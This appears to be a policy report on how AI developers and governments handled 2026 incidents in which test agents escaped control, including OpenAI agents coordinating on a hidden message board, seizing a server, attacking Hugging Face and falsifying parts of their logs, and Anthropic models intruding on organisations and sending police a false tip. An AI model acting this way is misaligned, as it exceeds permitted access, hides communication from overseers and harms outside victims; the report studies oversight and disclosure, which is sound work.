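The first serious test of these reporting rules came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. California's reporting requirement had been in force for six months and the European Union's for eleven. Even so, the public learned of the attack from the two companies, and a California official later said that OpenAI had not been required to report it to the state.

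### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

OpenAI staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company understood them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, tightened its settings and told the software's maker about the flaw, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating.

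The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens. It also warned other potential victims that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a downloadable Chinese model instead. A confidential report to a state agency would not have given users and other potential victims these warnings.

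OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received a new internal alert on 19 July, and the next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could compare its own alert with Hugging Face's post.

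OpenAI disclosed the event within about a day of recognising it, much faster than California's 15-day limit would have required. But 55 days had passed since the first warning sign, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that period. OpenAI has since promised rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a test.

The speed of OpenAI's announcement is only weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its involvement secret for long.

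### Which rules applied

The California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four triggers require a death, an injury or some other catastrophe that has already happened, and nobody had been hurt.

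The remaining trigger, deception of the developer, is more debatable. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records. SB 53 exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. A prosecutor could argue that the exemption did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The emergency office evidently read the law more narrowly. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

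European law had a different gap. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the act exempts testing before that. OpenAI says an internal research model it never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI has said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved, which implies that Sol was already on sale. The exemption therefore covers only part of the event at best.

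The Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but it concerns a different event. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters established that the company's leaders had already known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the act requires. It is also unclear which of the EU code's deadlines applied, if any, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage.

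### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, an evaluation organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and twice invited them back, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

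The investigation also corrected part of the company's account. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had tried to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An official who received only OpenAI's initial report would have been slightly wrong about what the models were trying to do.

OpenAI set the terms, however. It limited the inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first sighting in May and the days in July when the company worked out what had happened. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The inquiry could therefore explain what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which a regulator would ask first.

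OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything important. Still, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than the National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need airlines' permission to investigate.

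Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR has at least eight weeks and may look at records from outside the period of the incidents. It may also question employees, and Anthropic permits them to share confidential information. METR has also proposed, The Decoder reported, that all AI companies systematically log such incidents and open the worst of them to deeper investigation, though this would still be voluntary.

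### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, though it reached only two of the three at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

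On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The AI Incident Database entry on these tests lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same to three companies, as the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

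In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases that it had found by widening its search. They included the visa forms on the State Department's website and a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

| Incident | Discovery | Disclosure | Channel | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, the same week; OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Company websites, law enforcement | None, according to California; doubtful in the EU |
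| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public | Direct notice, company website | None in California |
| Anthropic's model targets real people in a British government test | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Institute's announcement | American state laws do not bind testers |
| Meta's model enters a company's systems | Outside tester, who told Meta | 5 August | Statement to the press | None in California |
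| OpenAI agents occupy a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | 5 September | Public confirmation, report to the European Commission | None in California; unclear in the EU |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip, 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October to the police, 9 October to the public | Direct notice, company report, White House briefing | None under SB 53 |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa forms | Anthropic, late September | 8 October to the State Department, public the next day | Direct notice, White House briefing | None under SB 53 |

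People outside the developer discovered four of the seven events, and Anthropic found the other three by reviewing old records. In April an outsider also alerted Anthropic to a separate security failure, in which contractors were using its models, including one of its most capable, without permission. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes and described the case in a later safety report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

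Anthropic's delays resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic took up to three months to notice the intrusions it disclosed in July, then three days to tell the organisations. It found the police tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. For the visa forms, the delay depends on a disputed date. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the delay more than a year, while other accounts give the month without the year. In each case, a stricter deadline after discovery would have saved days, while routine checks of the records might have saved months. The German wiki is an exception because OpenAI's leaders already knew about it, so a deadline might have forced them to disclose it sooner.

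### Did one disclosure prompt the others?

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which says that OpenAI's disclosure led it to start its review. The timing supports this, since the April records had been available for three months and Anthropic began searching them two days after the announcement. Anthropic has some interest in being seen to learn from others' mistakes, but no other explanation fits the dates as well.

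Meta's case shows a less direct influence. Meta and Anthropic used the same outside testing firm, Irregular. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported that Irregular told Reuters Meta's incident was the "exact same" problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular identified the breach and alerted Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Irregular had heard about the fault from Anthropic on 27 July, so it had good reason to check its work for other clients, though the reports don't say that this is how it found the breach. Meta may have made its public statement because the news site The Information had published the story earlier that day.

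The only evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted those of the British institute and Google is that theirs came later. Other developments that summer could explain the timing. Models had become much better at hacking, so incidents of this kind were probably becoming more common everywhere, and journalists were looking for them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). A company about to list has reason to publish bad news early, since investors may sue if it emerges after they buy shares.

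Outside scrutiny led Anthropic to find at least one more incident. While gathering records for METR in August, the company noticed a set of test runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January. In a September assessment, Anthropic said it had since searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

One disclosure clearly led a rival to conduct its own search, which probably helped to expose a fault at a supplier that a third company also used. This doesn't show that companies will generally follow a rival's example, because all of these disclosures came within a few months, during intense press coverage, and the companies admitted things that several competitors had already admitted. The first company to report a new kind of failure in a quiet year would not have those conditions to make disclosure easier.

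### What governments did next

State officials reacted first. A group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). California's attorney general opened his own investigation in August, which led to the November lawsuit. That lawsuit doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was required to file a report with the state.

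The federal government demanded incident reports in October, after incidents involving its own websites. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with law enforcement and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional" and said it would not tolerate late notices. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* pointed out.

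The demand goes further than any state law because it covers incidents that haven't injured anyone. It is also much vaguer. The statement doesn't define an incident or specify when the clock starts for reporting one "immediately". For the police tip, the clock could have started on 18 July, when the model sent the form, or on 28 September, when Anthropic found it. A few days after the statement, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. He will have to answer those questions and decide whether companies should report hacks and jailbreaks by outsiders through the same channel as unprompted behaviour by a model.

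The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. It then asks them to strengthen their controls before restarting, as Hoefer explains.

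The guidance would have changed the summer's events more than SB 53 could. Its definition of an incident doesn't require harm to outsiders, so OpenAI had an incident by 5 July at the latest, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. A developer following the guidance would have looked for the root cause before resuming, and might have discovered the message board. OpenAI changed the server but resumed hacking tests two days later, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

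That reading benefits from hindsight, and a company under commercial pressure can ignore voluntary guidance. The reading still suggests a better trigger for a reporting law than physical injury. A state could require a report of any serious case in which a model defeats the controls meant to contain it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also writing their own rules. In September OpenAI said that the industry needed common standards for reporting such events and promised its own framework within weeks. Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. When Michael or a legislature drafts a common rule, companies that have written their own criteria will be able to offer them as a model and will have an interest in the rule resembling them.

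### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack if Newsom had signed it in 2024. Wiener had a political interest in saying so, since he was running for Congress, but his claim is reasonable given the bill's text. Developers would have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. An incident did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least 500 million dollars in damage, or something comparably grave.

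OpenAI could have disputed that condition, since its agents were trying to do well in a test and the harm to Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe. The attorney general could have replied that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company's systems is the kind of evidence the condition was meant to cover. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, especially since OpenAI itself called the event unprecedented, but no court ever had to interpret the clause.

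Even if the bill covered the attack, a report might have added little. If the 72 hours had begun on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report would have been due two days after the company told the public. The bill would have made a difference only if it had also covered the takeover of the internal server on 5 July. A report on that would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But whoever filed it would have had to recognise the takeover as a sign of catastrophic risk, and at the time OpenAI's responders treated it as a security fault they had fixed.

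SB 1047's other duties are just as hard to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigned for the bill, argued that SB 1047 would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more measures against loss of control. An auditor might have asked why tests with such capable models shared a server. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would probably not have helped, because OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June but its staff saw no need to. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna said Congress should regulate the training methods involved.

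Wiener is therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have created a duty to report. It is much less certain that this duty would have prevented the attack or revealed it sooner. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and has since called for SB 53 to be stronger, so the company now accepts that the current threshold is too high.

### Did disclosure raise or lower trust?

Each announcement contained bad news about a model and some evidence of the developer's honesty, and people reacted to both at once. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, one of the companies the agents broke into, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. His thanks appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, so they are partly a courtesy. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its strongest security models. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, criticised how long Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip, although a spam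 filter had stopped it before it reached detectives.

Security specialists and competitors judged the companies by how much they disclosed and how hard they had looked. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Nolan that he found Anthropic's review of its own records encouraging but the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way.

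Anthropic's July disclosure is a stronger signal of willingness to report than OpenAI's, because the two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet, at least for a while. The disclosure became somewhat less valuable when Anthropic had to revise its explanation. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, and shows why regulators should treat any explanation given in the first week as provisional.

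Officials mostly became more suspicious. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received an answer two weeks later. Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" because the company had withheld its logs and had not said how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. He had also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August, possibly after answering him. Casar objected that no one outside the company could test its assurances, so more disclosure of the same kind would not have satisfied him. Anthropic partly addressed this objection when it later published the Mythos 5 record, in which a model uploaded malicious software.

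In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, similarly said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the attack fell below the reporting threshold, she could not tell from the lack of a report whether OpenAI would file one when required.

The effect of the disclosures on the public is harder to isolate, because news of the attacks would have alarmed people however it emerged, and most people have no way to weigh a company's candour against the event it is admitting. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. They know the systems better than the public does, but the letter doesn't show whether the disclosures or the incidents persuaded them.

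OpenAI's handling of the wiki probably did the most damage to its credibility. On 28 July it said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may have been true, but outsiders then exposed an incident its leaders had known about for weeks, which gave readers reason to wonder what else the company had judged too minor to mention.

Companies have also seen how the government may respond to voluntary reports. Anthropic voluntarily reported the October cases to the White House and described their real-world impact as minimal. The Force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, and officials demanded that the company compensate those affected. That demand is fair, since outsiders should not bear the cost of a developer's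 test. But calling the conduct fraudulent invites lawsuits against a company that came forward, and the Force offered no protection in return for early reporting. A developer that finds a minor case in its old records next year, with no journalist or victim looking into it, will consider that response when deciding whether to report.

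## What do competing labs tell one another?

A developer that is wary of telling the government about a failure can still warn its competitors, whose models may have the same fault. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. In September 2026 the heads of several labs said that AI development should slow down. Labs can mostly share warnings lawfully, but an agreement between them to slow down may be unlawful.

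### The Forum's agreement

Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year settling what they could share and how to protect themselves legally. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. The last column below is an inference about what a report in each category could reveal.

| Category | Examples | What a report may reveal about the sender |
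|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), harmful material planted in training data | Its safeguards had a hole |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how | Attackers had chosen it as a target |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models acting on their own | How advanced its models are |

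The Forum has published little about how reports pass between companies. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. The agreement allows the same kind of notice for material too sensitive to publish. Researchers still can't contact competitors directly because, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to allow it.

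The agreement is voluntary, so a member may keep a discovery to itself. It covers risks to national security and public safety, but not most everyday harms, such as a chatbot's effect on children. The three categories do not include release dates or training plans. Only members receive the information, and unlike incident reporting, the agreement does not require anyone to tell an authority.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test questions for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures, such as the number of reports or how many led to a fix. A count would reveal no secrets, and NASA publishes one for its aviation reports. Without one, outsiders must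 rely on the statements of a body that the companies run.

OpenAI could have used the channel to warn other labs about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because models acting on their own are on the list of concerning capabilities. But Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to search its own records. OpenAI had understood the attack for only a day before that announcement, so a private warning could hardly have come much sooner. However, OpenAI's responders had found on 5 July that agents had seized an internal server. If OpenAI had told other labs about that, they could have checked their own test environments two weeks earlier. The dates Anthropic gives suggest that it either received no such warning or did not act on one.

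### Sharing signs of copying

The best-documented use of the Forum also protects its members' revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which competitors train models on the answers of stronger ones, which breaches the terms of service.

One argument for stopping distillation is safety, because a distilled model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that copying had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. But copiers also sell cheaper rival products, so the companies would have reason to cooperate against copying even if they didn't care about safety. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence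 that they would share information when doing so cost them money.

Even with both motives, the labs have cooperated little. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said members had to be cautious about competition law even when discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". They could usefully compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and hashed prompts. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a text, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

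### Who is outside

No start-ups belong to the Forum, and neither do xAI, Mistral or any of the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies use the channel to catch Chinese labs copying them, so a Chinese lab could hardly join it.

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly, but only some of them belong to the Forum. The signers include xAI and Nvidia, which are not Forum members, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which could close part of this gap.

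### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already publicly available. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API and relaxed some of the outer safety filters that would have blocked the tests, but neither shared model weights.

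Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help a simulated user with harmful projects. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. On some factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which kept its errors low. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

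Some of these findings are more believable because the lab that published them gained nothing commercially by doing so. Anthropic, for example, reported that a competitor's model was at least as well behaved as its own. The comparisons were rough, however, because each lab had more experience getting the best out of its own models than out of the other's.

Neither company published what it spent, but the exercise took researchers' time and carried the risk that a competitor would publish something embarrassing. Testing models already on sale kept that risk low, but the results came too late to affect the release. The companies called the exercise a pilot and set no date for another. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for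 AI antitrust exemptions*. That suggests continuing contact, but it is not a second round of published tests.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

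Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive would probably not be a defense. It cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

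The risk therefore depends on what the labs agree to do:

| Agreement between labs | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and attackers | Low | It resembles sharing about cyberattacks, which the authorities have approved |
| Test one another's models | Low, if each lab decides alone how to respond | It does not limit what anyone sells |
| Write a common safety test through a standards body | Moderate | Courts check whether the process is fair to outsiders |
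| Hold back any model that fails the test | Higher | It restricts releases, although standards bodies do something similar for other products |
| Delay all releases or cap training computation | High | A court may see a plain limit on output |

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, because the statement could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and in 2015 Congress passed a law to protect them. That law does not cover most AI risks. The two agencies have also withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. Their private rulings on particular plans often take months.

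On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would protect companies that share information about listed risks, including weapons, model theft, loss of control and AI that improves itself. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's development or release. Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the restriction, but the notice would stay secret and they would not have to wait for approval.

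If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their action serving other aims. That would be hard to prove, because a plaintiff would point out that a joint delay saves every participant the high cost of frontier training and that stopping copiers protects sales. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall danger, for example by giving a careless outsider time to catch up.

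Just Security supports the bill in an article by people who had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. The article attributes much of the labs' reluctance to fear of competition law, but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. Officials are less convinced that an exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep out challengers. His predecessor Lina Khan and the former head of the Justice Department's competition division, Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

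Most of the specialists surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a special antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had meanwhile tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. In mid-November the specialists were still discussing an exemption as a proposal.

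Guidance from federal officials is probably enough for warnings and tests. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, which suggests that caution is a bigger obstacle than the law. But guidance would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing over a joint delay, and successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Labs can avoid part of the problem by working through standards bodies. The competition scholar Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that courts generally accept reasonable safety standards, and that members of a standards body may agree not to use a product found unsafe. Insurers can then refuse to cover products that don't meet the standards. But companies have abused such bodies. Makers of steel electrical conduit once organised a vote in the National Fire Protection Association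 to keep plastic conduit out of its building code. An AI standards body dominated by closed-model companies could exclude downloadable models in the same way.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and revealing a lead

A company loses legal protection for a trade secret if it does not take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab needs confidentiality terms before it tells a rival anything valuable. The Forum supplies these terms to its members. Testing carries another risk, because a competitor with easier access to a model can learn from its answers. In August 2025, the month OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. It kept access open for safety testing, so a lab can allow such testing without giving a rival general access.

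Warnings can also become evidence in a lawsuit. A lab that tells five competitors about a dangerous fault creates a dated record that all six knew of it. If any of them then releases a model with the same fault and someone is hurt, a plaintiff will ask for those messages. The Senate bill would not protect the company in such a lawsuit, because it covers only competition claims. A lawyer might therefore advise a company not to send the warning, or not to ask for one.

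Labs' remaining fear is that they will reveal a lead, which mainly affects the third of the Forum's categories. Like an incident report, a warning that models can now find a certain kind of software flaw reveals what the sender's own model can do. It also shows competitors that the goal is achievable, which may be the most useful thing they could learn. The Forum's shared test questions partly solve this problem, because a lab can help others detect a dangerous ability without disclosing whether its own model has it.

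### How banks and airlines do it

Banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). A 1998 presidential directive had encouraged critical industries to set up such centres. A bank that detects an attack can send the centre the attackers' addresses and methods, anonymously if it prefers. Staff pass the warning to other members, with a colour code showing how widely they may share it. Because the centre has thousands of members, they can't tell which bank sent an anonymous report, whereas the Forum's six members could rarely hide who had sent one.

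Banks also reveal little about their products when they describe a thief. Among the Forum's reports, those on threats are most like this and those on capabilities are least like it.

Airlines have a similar centre for cyberattacks, founded in 2014, but their pooling of safety data is a better comparison for AI. Since 2007, American airlines have given flight records and crew reports to a Federal Aviation Administration programme. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, holds the data. It looks for hazards that no airline could spot alone and shows each airline how it compares with the industry, without identifying any competitor. An AI version could collect records of models defeating their controls and tell each lab whether its rate was unusual. The labs would first have to count such events in the same way, and they would have to trust whoever held the data.

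Both industries also have government backing that AI companies lack. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects banks and airlines that share information about attacks, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that its latest renewal lasted only until the end of September 2026. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Gold Eagle covers flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so faults in the models themselves are still left to the Forum.

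### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei wanted development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

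Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. The labs might also limit training computation or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included China. Amodei acknowledged that the second step might need government mediation or a waiver of competition law.

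Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace.

Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Three days after the essay, Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new rules and an exemption. The Accord later that month set no limit on pace. AI companies nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Meanwhile Ferguson, who also became a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, opened an investigation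 into several leading developers for possibly deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Critics outside the government made a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and asked why the industry should police itself. Hovenkamp objected that competitors left to choose a common speed would choose the most profitable one, which might not be the safest. These are good reasons for an outsider to set the limits, but weaker reasons for having no limits.

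### Talk that informs and talk that binds

A statement informs competitors if it changes what they expect a lab to do, and it binds the lab if breaking it would hurt the lab. Musk's three words did little to inform or bind, since they contained no promise. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the steps of Amodei's plan. The first step restricts Anthropic, requires it to spend money and give up confidentiality, and lets outsiders publish bad news, so it works as a costly signal. The other two steps are requests that would also restrict its competitors.

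Anthropic has acted on the first step by hiring the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for 1 billion dollars over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article in The American Conservative. Accenture would then earn 200 million dollars a year from Anthropic, which gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. The bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared his evaluators work for the government.

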